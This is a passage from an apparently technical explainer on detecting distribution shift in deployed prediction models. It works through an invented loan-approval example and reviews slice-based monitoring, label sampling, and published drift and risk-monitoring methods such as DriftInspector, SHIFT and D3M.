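The best recent evidence on shifts over time comes from *TabDivER* (2026), which tested models on six industrial datasets where the training records are older than the test records. As the link between features and labels changes, similar records can have different labels, so a method that looks up similar past cases may retrieve outdated ones. A lender should therefore expect some concept shift, especially if it uses its model in a new region, but none of these studies gives a reliable rate of shift for a model that stays in one market.

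### Movement within a slice

Input shift can also go unnoticed, because a slice's size does not depend on where its members are inside it. Suppose the loan model is wrong about 30% of the applicants who earn $55,000 to $60,000, but only 6% of the others in slice B. In the baseline data, incomes in B are spread evenly from $30,000 to $60,000, so a sixth of its members are in the top $5,000. The error rate in B is

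1/6 × 30% + 5/6 × 6% = 5% + 5% = 10%.

Later, everyone in B earns $55,000 to $60,000. B still makes up 20% of applicants, but its error rate has tripled to 30%, and the overall error rate has risen from 9.5% to 13.5%. There has been no concept shift, because the model is as accurate as before at any given income.

*When to Trust a PFN* gives a general reason for this. When only the inputs shift, the change in accuracy depends entirely on the share of inputs that moves into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. Inputs can enter that region without leaving their slice, so accuracy can fall while slice sizes stay the same.

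Singh and colleagues use a formula that separates movement within a group from concept shift. Let Z₀(x) be the model's expected error on input *x* in the baseline period and Z₁(x) its expected error in deployment. The change in a slice's error rate is then the sum of two parts:

- **Movement:** the average of Z₀ over the slice's new members, minus its average over the old members.
- **Concept shift:** the average of Z₁ − Z₀ over the new members.

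In slice B, movement accounts for all 20 points. The lender could estimate the movement part from old labels and new inputs if it had enough baseline data to estimate Z₀ for each kind of applicant. It would need new labels to estimate the concept-shift part.

Singh and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts which hospital patients will return unexpectedly. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1 points when it moved from an academic hospital to one that serves a different population. The test for input shift identified a group containing 41.8% of the new hospital's patients, and accuracy for this group had fallen by 15.4 points. The number of emergency visits was the feature that best explained the loss, and the two hospitals had extracted it from their records in different ways. After the researchers corrected this, input shift no longer caused a significant loss in any group.

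Narrower slices are a simpler remedy. If the lender splits B at $55,000, it can easily see the upper part grow from 3.3% to 20% of all applicants. It could also detect a much milder change. If the upper part only doubled to 6.7%, B's error rate would be 14%, and the growth would be about seven standard errors in a batch of 2,000.

A bank might still dismiss that milder change. Many banks use the population stability index (PSI), which is the sum of (*s*′ − *s*) · ln(*s*′/*s*) over ranges of a feature called bins, where *s* and *s*′ are a bin's old and new shares. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) cites a rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 is a sign of a shift. With A, B and C as the bins, any movement inside B gives a PSI of zero. After the split at $55,000, the doubling gives a PSI of about 0.03, which is still below the 0.1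 threshold.

### Inputs outside the slices

Suppose the lender starts to accept applicants from a second country. They soon make up 5% of the total, and the model is wrong about half of them. If their incomes are similar to everyone else's, A, B and C stay the same size, but the overall error rate rises to

0.95 × 9.5% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 11.5%.

The rules for A, B and C do not mention the country, so the new applicants join the existing slices. Slice A also has no upper limit on income, so it includes an applicant who earns $5 million even if nobody in the baseline data earned more than $200,000. Likewise, k-means puts every new input in the nearest cluster, however far away that is.

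Slices defined by specific categories have the opposite problem, because new inputs may match none of them. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes sales data in which new products and customers appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one set of prediction tasks, six of the seven features had no overlap between the training and test data. Some of this change may be unimportant, since a new product number doesn't always mean a new kind of product. But a weak slice defined by a rule such as "product = 1047" would have become empty, and the one-sided test would have raised no alarm because it detects only growth.

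New inputs can also have correct answers that the model cannot give. Ackerman and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that sorts pictures into cats and dogs and then receives rabbits, every one of which it will get wrong. In their experiments, they trained models on nine of the ten handwritten digits and added the tenth after deployment. They tracked the models' confidence, which can fall on unfamiliar inputs even if nobody has defined a slice for them. But confidence scores from before and after the change overlapped a good deal, so they used a separate method to find individual images that might show the new digit.

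It is also unclear what to call such a change. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails for inputs that appear in only one dataset, because there is no earlier p(y given x) to compare with the new one. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong describes an employment model trained only on people aged 25 or under and then used on everyone. Most of its errors on older people occur because the training data included none, and he suggests collecting and labeling new examples.

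The lender can at least count the unfamiliar inputs by adding a slice for "any category or value not in the baseline data", which would have grown from zero to 5% when the second country was added. The density-based slices described earlier include such categories.

Weak slices can also leave out familiar inputs. Ackerman and colleagues expect changes in these inputs to matter less, and add that slices on related features may reveal the changes indirectly. This is reasonable for common kinds of input, but a rare group may be missing from the weak slices only because it had too few baseline records. Suppose the model is wrong about 60% of a group that makes up 20 of the 10,000 baseline applicants. If the group grows to 3% of applicants, the overall error rate rises by about 1.4 percentage points.

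### Weak slices that go out of date

A list of weak slices applies to one model at one time. Suppose the lender retrains its model to do better on slice C. The error rate in C falls from 40% to 10%, but the error rate in B rises from 10% to 25%. The overall error rate is still 3.5% + 5% + 1% = 9.5%, so the lender may not realise that B has replaced C as the weak slice.

If B then grows from 20% to 30% of applicants and A shrinks to 60%, the overall error rate rises to 11.5%. The lender's weak-slice test still counts only C, whose share has not changed. If the lender instead combined all three sizes with the error rates from before retraining, it would estimate an overall error rate of 10%. The lender can fix this by searching for weak slices and remeasuring every slice's error rate each time the model changes.

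Concept shift can also make the list of weak slices out of date, and a new search may not fix it. After the rise in rents, slice A contains 1,050 of the 1,650 errors per 10,000 applicants. But its error rate is 15%, below the overall rate of 16.5%, so A still does not count as a weak slice. An operator with new labels should therefore also compare each slice's error rate with its earlier value.

### Features nobody records

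Concept shift can be an ordinary input shift in a feature that is missing from the data. If *u* is the missing feature, then

p(y given x) = sum over u of p(u given x) · p(y given x and u).

Even if p(y given x and u) stays the same, p(y given x) changes when *u* becomes more or less common among people with the same recorded features.

Suppose some applicants in slice A have large debts to friends or relatives, which the application form does not ask about. The model is wrong about 41% of these applicants and 1% of the others in A. In the baseline data, applicants with such debts make up 10% of slice A, so A's error rate is 4.1% + 0.9% = 5%. When rents rise, more people borrow privately, and the indebted group grows to 35% of A. A's error rate is now 14.35% + 0.65% = 15%, as in the earlier example. If the lender had recorded these debts, it could have seen the slice "above $60,000 with private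 debts" grow from 7% to 24.5% of all applicants.

WhyShift includes a real case in which researchers moved an income-prediction model from California to Puerto Rico, where the main language is Spanish. According to Namkoong, the model had no information about language, and adding language features improved its performance in Puerto Rico. The link between features and income had changed most in occupations that require language skills. The employment model that Cai and colleagues moved from West Virginia to Maryland had a similar problem, which Namkoong attributes to a missing education feature.

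The missing feature might describe something other than the customer. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that the agent who makes a sales call can affect the outcome even when the mix of people in the marketing campaign is stable. A company could count calls by agent even if its model never uses that information. But it can do this only for features that somebody thinks of, so it still needs labels to reveal the rest.

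### Offsetting flows

A slice's size changes only by the difference between how many people join it and how many leave. Suppose that out of every 10,000 applicants, slice C contains 600 people with steady jobs and 400 students. The model makes errors on 20% of the workers and 70% of the students, for a total of 120 + 280 = 400 errors. Then 300 of the workers go to another lender, and 300 more students apply. C still contains 1,000 people, but the model now makes 60 + 490 = 550 errors on them, which raises the error rate across all applicants from 9.5% to 11%.

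The effect is the same as movement within a slice, and a slice for "students below $30,000" would reveal it by growing from 4% to 7%. Some operators can also count how many people enter and leave each slice. A card company can do this because it has many of the same customers from month to month. If 300 of a slice's 1,000 customers leave and 300 others join, its size is unchanged, but 30% of its members are new. The lender cannot count these changes because most of its applicants are new each time.

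Changes can also offset each other over time. In one scenario in the 2020 study by Ackerman and colleagues, the new digit makes up half of the images for 15 batches and then disappears. During those batches, the model is wrong about at least half of the images. But if an operator combined the 50 batches that followed the digit's first appearance, the digit would make up only 15% of the images. Shorter windows are better for detecting such bursts, although each window contains fewer records.

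### Slow drift and moving baselines

Some operators compare each month's slice sizes with the previous month's, which can miss a gradual shift. Suppose slice C grows by half a percentage point a month for 20 months, from 10% to 20% of applicants, while A shrinks from 70% to 60%. The error rate rises from 9.5% to 13%. With 2,000 applicants a month, chance alone makes C's share differ by about 0.95 points between two months, so an increase of 0.5 points is hard to detect. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level would raise an alarm in about 8% of months, compared with 5% if nothing were changing.

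By the sixth month, C's expected share of 13% would be about four standard errors above a fixed baseline of 10,000 applicants.

The lender may have good reason to update its baseline, for example after it retrains its model on recent data and the old baseline no longer matches the model. But if it moves the baseline without collecting new labels, it treats everything that has changed so far as normal, and it has no error rates for the slices in the new baseline. It is safer to compare each month with both a recent baseline and the last one that had labels.

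The lender could also test for a trend. *dashi* (2026), which describes software for studying shifts in data, warns that slow drift may go unnoticed until somebody revises the model. It recommends alarm thresholds based on trends. A straight line fitted to C's share over the first 12 months would have a slope about eight times its standard error.

In 2020, Ackerman and colleagues used a change-point model instead. After each new record, the model splits the whole history into "before" and "after" at every possible point and finds the split where the two sides differ most. It raises an alarm if that difference exceeds a threshold, which increases over time to control false alarms. Their scenarios included a slow drift in which the new digit's share rose by five percentage points every three batches.

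These methods detect drift only if it affects the inputs. *dashi* gives two medical examples of slow change, an ageing population and evolving guidelines. Counting patients by age would eventually reveal the ageing. New guidelines might change which treatment is correct for the same patient, and no baseline for the inputs would reveal that.

### What would reveal each shift

The error rates in this table are for the invented lender as a whole, which starts at 9.5% in every case.

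| Shift | Effect on slice sizes | New error rate | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept shift in slice A | None | 16.5% | New labels |
| Concept shift in 2% of applicants | None | 11.4% | New labels for that subgroup |
| Movement within slice B | None | 13.5% | Narrower slices |
| Applicants from a new country | None if their incomes are similar | 11.5% | A count of unfamiliar values |
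| Growth in B after retraining | B grows, but the lender tests only C | 11.5% | A new search for weak slices |
| More applicants with unrecorded debts | None | 16.5% | Recording the debts, or new labels |
| Students replace workers in slice C | None | 11% | A slice for low-earning students |
| Slow growth of slice C | Too small to notice from month to month | 13% | A fixed baseline or a test for trends |

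## Using labels and other checks alongside slice sizes

In five of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues ran in 2025, practitioners easily noticed shifts in their data but struggled to tell faults from harmless changes. "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down," one participant said of the team's metrics. Slice sizes also change for harmless reasons, so an operator needs other evidence, most usefully new labels, to tell whether a change reflects a fault.

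### How teams interpret shifts now

Four of the groups broke their metrics down by segment. Three used categories the business already had, such as country, market or device type, and one defined segments with rules on features.

When a model's predictions shifted, the team compared the model's slices. Some had more false positives and others more false negatives, but all had changed. This suggested an internal fault, and the team traced the shift to an outage in a system that supplied the data. Real events often affect only some slices, as a national holiday may change sales in one country and not in others. This distinction is only a rule of thumb, because a recession can change every slice and a broken data feed can change just one.

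Teams also asked analysts, who knew about marketing campaigns and supply problems. The teams had no systematic record of such events, so they had to ask again after each alert. Misreading a shift can hurt a model's performance. For example, one team's model sometimes learned a temporary pattern during retraining, then did worse once the pattern disappeared.

Two groups complained of too many false alarms. One of them acts only when several signals change together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions. The lender could also wait to act until both slice C grows and the approval rate falls. That would filter out changes that do not affect the model's predictions, but it would not filter out harmless changes that do affect them.

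Two groups got better evidence by not acting on their models' predictions for a small share of cases. This let them observe outcomes that their decisions would otherwise have hidden. Two other groups could not do this because of regulations or the risk to the business. For the lender, this would mean approving a few applicants whatever the model predicts.

### Labelling a sample from each slice

Suppose the lender decides to find out the correct answer for 300 of this month's applicants. It has to lend to all 300, including some it would normally reject, and wait a year. (A hospital could get the equivalent labels from a radiologist within days.) The lender then measures the error rate in each slice's sample and combines the results:

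estimated error rate = sum of s′ · ê,

where *s*′ is the slice's current size and *ê* is the error rate in its sample. Unlike Mandoline, this calculation uses new error rates, so it remains valid after a concept shift. The sizes come from counting every applicant, so nearly all the uncertainty is in *ê*. The standard error is

√[sum of s′² · e(1 − e)/n],

where *e* is the slice's true error rate and *n* is its number of labels.

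Allocating 300 labels in proportion to slice size gives A, B and C 210, 60 and 30. A more precise method also uses the variation in results within each slice. A prediction is either wrong or right, so the standard deviation of the errors is √[e(1 − e)], or 0.218 in A, 0.300 in B and 0.490 in C. Multiplying these by the slice sizes gives 0.153, 0.060 and 0.049, and dividing the 300 labels in those proportions gives 175, 69 and 56. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces this rule, known as Neyman allocation, to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman.

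The next table compares the options, assuming the slices still have their baseline sizes and error rates. The margins of error are for 95% confidence.

| Allocation | Labels in A | Labels in B | Labels in C | Margin, overall error rate | Margin, error rate in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ignoring slices | about 210 | about 60 | about 30 | 3.3 points | about 17.5 points |
| Proportional to size | 210 | 60 | 30 | 3.1 points | 17.5 points |
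| Size times standard deviation | 175 | 69 | 56 | 3.0 points | 12.8 points |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3.4 points | 9.6 points |

*Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) cites the textbook result that proportional allocation is more precise than ignoring the slices. The two are equally precise if every slice has the same error rate. Equal allocation, which *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) also analyses, is the least precise overall here but the most precise for slice C. A lender mainly worried about its weak slice might therefore prefer equal allocation.

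Neyman allocation improves the overall estimate only slightly. Proportional allocation would need 330 labels to match it, and a random sample that ignored the slices would need 377. According to *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), the gain may be small if the standard deviations are similar or if the operator estimates them badly. On one image dataset, Neyman allocation gave too few labels to images the model seemed likely to get right, although the results there varied considerably.

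Concept shift can cause the same problem for the lender. Suppose the error rate in A has risen from 5% to 15%, but the lender still allocates labels using the old rates. Its margin is then 4.2 points, slightly worse than the 4.1 points from proportional allocation. *TS-Neyman* updates the allocation as labels arrive. It uses Thompson sampling, which bases decisions on random draws from the values that are plausible given the evidence so far. A hospital that receives labels every day could use such a method, but a lender that waits a year for each label could not adjust in time.

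### Labels for slices that have not changed size

An operator may want to use all its labels on the slices whose sizes have changed. Suppose C grows from 10% to 15% of the lender's applicants, B shrinks from 20% to 15%, and A stays at 70%. The lender labels 150 applicants in each of B and C, finds the usual error rates of 10% and 40%, and assumes that A's is still 5%. It estimates an overall error rate of 11%, with an apparent margin of error of 1.4 points.

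If rising rents have meanwhile tripled A's error rate to 15%, the true overall rate is 18%. No number of extra labels in B and C would reveal this. With sixty labels in A, we would expect to find about nine model errors instead of three, and a one-sided test at the 0.05 level would detect the change about four times in five.

The lender must also account for how it allocated the labels when it calculates the overall error rate. If it used 175, 69 and 56 labels and no slice had changed, it would find about 38 mistakes among the 300 applicants, or 12.7%. This is higher than 9.5% only because of the extra labels in C. Weighting each slice's error rate by the slice's size gives the correct 9.5%.

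### Error rates in many subgroups

In some fields, labels eventually arrive for nearly every record. An online advertiser, for example, soon learns who clicked. Giobergia, de Alfaro and colleagues designed their program, DriftInspector, for such cases. It tracks the model's accuracy on each of the frequent combinations of values described earlier, including the one with no conditions, which covers every record.

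The program compares a reference window with a current window. If the model gets *a* records in a subgroup right and *b* wrong, the program estimates its accuracy there as

μ = (a + 1)/(a + b + 2).

Adding 1 to each count keeps the estimate away from 0% and 100% when there are few records. The variance of the estimate is

v = (a + 1)(b + 1)/[(a + b + 2)² · (a + b + 3)].

The test statistic is the change in accuracy divided by its standard error:

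t = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(v₁ + v₂),

where 1 and 2 stand for the two windows. The program reports a shift if *t* is above 5 for any subgroup.

Suppose 2% of the lender's applicants belong to a subgroup in which the model used to be right for 190 out of 200 applicants. Among 2,000 new applicants with labels, it is right for only 20 of the 40 in the subgroup. For the subgroup, *t* is 5.7, so the program raises an alarm. For all applicants, the error rate rises from 9.5% to 10.4% and *t* is only about 1.3.

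The threshold has to be high because there are so many subgroups. The census records contain 192,099 with a minimum size of 1%. If *t* followed a bell curve, it would exceed 5 by chance about 6 times in 10 million, so testing all of them would produce only about 0.1 false alarms per comparison on average. The high threshold also means that small samples rarely trigger an alarm. With only 300 labels, the lender would have about six in the 2% subgroup, and *t* would be only 2.7 if half of those six predictions were wrong.

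The researchers tested DriftInspector with two kinds of shift, each in a randomly chosen subgroup. In the census records, they reversed the correct answers for some members of the subgroup. In a collection of celebrity photographs, they blurred the subgroup's images. Neither shift changes slice sizes, because the census features and the descriptions of the photographs stay the same. The next table compares DriftInspector with two detectors that track overall accuracy.

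| Detector | Missed, census | False alarms, census | Missed, photographs | False alarms, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 14.6% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Page-Hinkley | 26.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 56.6% |
| ADWIN | 45.4% | 0% | 24.3% | 0% |

DriftInspector's advantage came from small subgroups. When the affected subgroup contained at least a tenth of the data, the overall detectors also did very well, much as they did on the Subgroup Agrawal benchmark. The census results may slightly overstate DriftInspector's performance, because the researchers used the same dataset to show that a threshold of about 5 works best for small subgroups.

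The program did not always do well when a shift affected everyone. It made no mistakes on two of four artificial datasets with such shifts, and was slightly worse than the best detector on a third. On the fourth, it missed 56% of the shifts and raised false alarms in 45% of the runs without a shift. The other detectors also did little better than guessing on that dataset.

An alarm usually comes with a long list of overlapping subgroups. In one experiment, the researchers blurred photographs that had four particular attributes. The program ranked that subgroup 17th, behind many narrower versions of it. An operator would probably recognise the shared attributes, but a person still has to interpret the list.

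### Testing for the cause of a loss

DriftInspector shows where accuracy has fallen, but not why. Singh and colleagues try to answer both questions with a framework called SHIFT. The operator first chooses the smallest subgroup worth protecting, perhaps 5% of the data, and the largest loss of performance it will tolerate. SHIFT then tests two hypotheses:

- Input shift has not caused a loss above the tolerance in any subgroup of at least that size.
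- Concept shift has not caused such a loss either.

Checking every possible subgroup would be impossible, so SHIFT divides the labelled records from both periods into two parts. It trains models on one part to estimate the expected error for each kind of input in each period. For concept shift, it selects the inputs whose expected error seems to have risen by more than the tolerance, then uses the other part to test whether the rise is real. The search for input shift also considers which inputs have become more common. SHIFT avoids the bias in FreaAI's p-values because it uses different records for the search and the test.

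After the lender's rents rise, for example, the test for concept shift could flag applicants who earn more than $60,000. The test for input shift should flag nothing, because the mix of applicants hasn't changed.

If either test finds a loss, SHIFT checks which features, alone or in groups, could explain it. Each check starts from the hypothesis that a change in the chosen features accounts for the loss in every subgroup, to within the tolerance. SHIFT lists those features as a possible cause unless the data contradict the hypothesis. With little data, the checks may rule out few explanations, so a long list may mean only that the sample was too small.

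In simulations with 8,000 records from each period, Singh and colleagues introduced shifts that affected only one subgroup. SHIFT detected 94% of the input shifts, compared with 46% for maximum mean discrepancy, and 56% of the concept shifts, compared with 26% for the better of two alternatives. It was worse at locating a loss than at detecting one, and identified the affected subgroup with an accuracy of only 41.9% in the simulation with input shift.

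Another simulation included a slight shift in a feature that affected neither the model's predictions nor the correct answers. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flagged that feature, but SHIFT correctly did not. A slice-size monitor could also raise an alarm over such a feature if the shift were significant.

The researchers then studied a model that predicts whether people have public health insurance. Its accuracy fell by 13.7 points when they moved it from Nebraska to Louisiana. SHIFT found both input shift and concept shift. Accuracy fell by 19.4 points in the subgroup with the concept shift, which contained about half of the people in Louisiana. Demographic features could explain the losses from both kinds of shift.

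Singh and colleagues used this result to choose how to repair the model. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random insured person than to a random uninsured one. The original AUC in Louisiana was 69.2%. Retraining on everyone with all the features raised it to 73.0%, while an update limited to the affected subgroup and the demographic features raised it to 74.8%. The confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. But retraining on everyone made predictions worse for some people. In the subgroup where predictions worsened most, the AUC was 41.8% after retraining on everyone and 66.4% after the targeted update, although both estimates are very uncertain.

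### Alarms for a rise in the error rate

An operator may first want to know only whether its model has become unacceptably worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that alarms should distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, not one type of shift from another. Their method compares two numbers:

- an upper bound on the baseline error rate, plus the rise that the operator will tolerate
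- a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment, which the program updates as labels arrive

It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the other number. The operator can check as often as they like without exceeding their limit on false alarms, as with an e-process.

With 10,000 baseline labels, a simple upper bound on the lender's original error rate is 10.9%. If the lender tolerates a rise of two percentage points, the alarm threshold is 12.9%. Suppose higher rents make the true error rate 16.5% from the first day of deployment. An ordinary lower bound on the error rate, valid for a single check, would typically exceed the threshold after about 400 labels. A bound that allows continuous checking is wider, so the lender would need more labels. If the slices change but the error rate stays at 9.5%, an alarm is unlikely.

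The method works for any kind of shift, including concept shift. It assumes that the labelled records are independent and representative of the inputs in each period. It also requires a limit on how bad a single mistake can be, which always exists when each prediction is scored only as right or wrong. The labels can arrive late, but this delays the alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network for reading handwritten digits on distorted images, tolerating a rise in the error rate of up to ten percentage points. Moving the digit within the image was the only distortion they tried that consistently exceeded this limit. To a person, it looks like the least harmful change, so an analyst judging the shifts by eye could easily have ranked them wrongly.

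*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* adds unlabelled records to this method. A second model predicts the correct answer for every input, and the program counts how often the deployed model disagrees with it. The estimate of the error rate is

(apparent error rate on unlabelled records) + (true error rate on labelled records) − (apparent error rate on labelled records).

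Suppose the lender has labels for 300 applicants and none for another 4,500. The second model disagrees with the loan model on 12% of the unlabelled applicants and 11% of the labelled ones, but the loan model is wrong on 15% of the labelled ones. The disagreement rate therefore seems to understate the error rate by four percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 12% + (15% − 11%) = 16%.

The correction makes the estimate right on average, even if the second model is poor. A poor model can make the estimate less precise, so the program gives the second model less weight when its predictions have recently been uninformative. If that weight is zero, the method uses only the true labels. Amoukou and colleagues' label-free test depends on an assumption about how many inputs it wrongly flags. Prediction-powered monitoring replaces that assumption with a small, random sample of labels from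 each period.

In the experiments, one labelled and 15 unlabelled records arrived at each step. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, a monitor that used only labels did so at about step 800, and a monitor without labels never did. In a second test, the researchers gave a language model harder questions, and the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. Using the unlabelled records therefore shortened the delay by about a fifth in the first test and an eighth in the second.

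Better second models shortened the average time to an alarm in the language-model test, from 509 steps with the weakest model to 450 with the strongest. Most of the experiments allowed a 25% probability of ever raising a false alarm, much more lenient than the usual 5%. A stricter limit would delay the alarms.

### Disagreement between models

Where no new labels exist, an operator can check whether equally plausible models give different answers. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* proposes a method called D3M, which has three steps:

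1. Train a neural network whose last layer is a probability distribution, so that the operator can draw many slightly different versions of its output.
2. Take batches of baseline inputs that the network did not see in training. For each batch, compare the network's usual predictions with those from many random draws, and record the largest share of disagreements.
3. Do the same for each batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 95% of the baseline batches.

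Suppose the largest disagreement is below 8% in 95% of the lender's baseline batches and reaches 12% in a new one. The training data constrain the answers about the new applicants less, so the model is probably less reliable on them. If the training data covered similar applicants well, disagreement should stay low even if slice sizes change a lot.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* presents D3M, whose main assumption, according to the project page, is that input shift causes the deterioration. Like every method that uses only inputs, D3M cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

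D3M and several other detectors, including Detectron, were tested on three datasets where the model was known to do worse after a shift. With 50 new inputs, D3M detected 69% of the shifts in heart-disease records, 74% in photographs and 99% in tissue slides. Detectron detected 82%, 83% and 96%, respectively. D3M has the practical advantage that, unlike Detectron, it does not need the original training data after deployment. But its results were erratic on small batches. For the heart-disease data, its average detection rate was 38% with 10 patients and 25% with 20, and the rate varied widely between runs.

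The researchers used a hospital dataset to test whether D3M could ignore harmless changes. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then ran it on later records. The data changed over time, but the model's performance hardly fell. D3M raised few alarms, while detectors that measured only the difference between the distributions raised many.

When a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was given increasing numbers of patients over 85, its performance fell and D3M detected the decline. A slice for patients over 85 would have grown from zero, showing which patients were new but not whether the model did worse on them. The two checks therefore complement each other when inputs shift.

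### The proposal for digital health

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want hospitals to make formal tests a routine part of monitoring. According to a review they cite, only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They argue that the usual approach, in which clinicians occasionally check average performance by hand, can miss problems until patients have been harmed. Their argument covers only models that make predictions, such as diagnoses and risk scores.

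One proposal is to test separately for a change in the data and a loss of performance. If a hospital finds a significant change in the data, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount and looks for the patients most affected. The tests for a change in the data must include one that uses labels, because concept shift would not trigger the performance test if they used only inputs.

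Dolin and colleagues describe two versions of the performance test, one that compares current performance with performance before deployment and one that compares it with a fixed minimum standard. The fixed standard protects against slow decline when an operator keeps updating its baseline. If the lender allowed the error rate to rise by up to two points a year and reset its baseline every year, the rate could go from 9.5% to 15% in four years without an alarm. A fixed limit of 12% would trigger an alarm before the rate reached 15%.

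They also suggest testing whether the joint distribution of the inputs and the model's correctness has changed. Such a test can reveal a problem in one group that an improvement in another hides, as when the lender's retrained model did better in slice C and worse in slice B. However, because the test also covers the inputs, it can flag a harmless shift in them, so the operator would still need to compare error rates within groups.

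The paper responds to three alternative approaches:

- **Continual learning** updates the model as new data arrive. It can adapt quickly, but it usually needs frequent labels, may learn from noise, and makes it harder for regulators to establish which version made a decision.
- **Bayesian change-point detection** calculates the probability that a change has occurred. It needs reliable prior assumptions, which hospitals rarely have, and shows when a change happened but not which patients it affected.
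- **Conformal prediction** attaches a set of possible answers to each prediction. It makes few assumptions about the shape of the data, but it can raise an alarm only after the sets have grown, and it does not separate input shift from concept shift.

These criticisms are reasonable, but some also apply to the tests that Dolin and colleagues prefer. A performance test needs labels too, and finding the affected patients after a significant result takes a further search. Podkopaev and Ramdas's argument also counts against starting with a test for any change in the data, because a large hospital would detect many harmless changes. The hospital could avoid investigating some of them by testing performance directly whenever labels arrive.

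Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of labels remains an open problem. One option they discuss is using an outcome that arrives sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. A hospital would get its labels two months earlier, but a change in how it follows up patients could alter the relationship between early and late readmissions, so the hospital would need to keep checking the early outcome against the later one.
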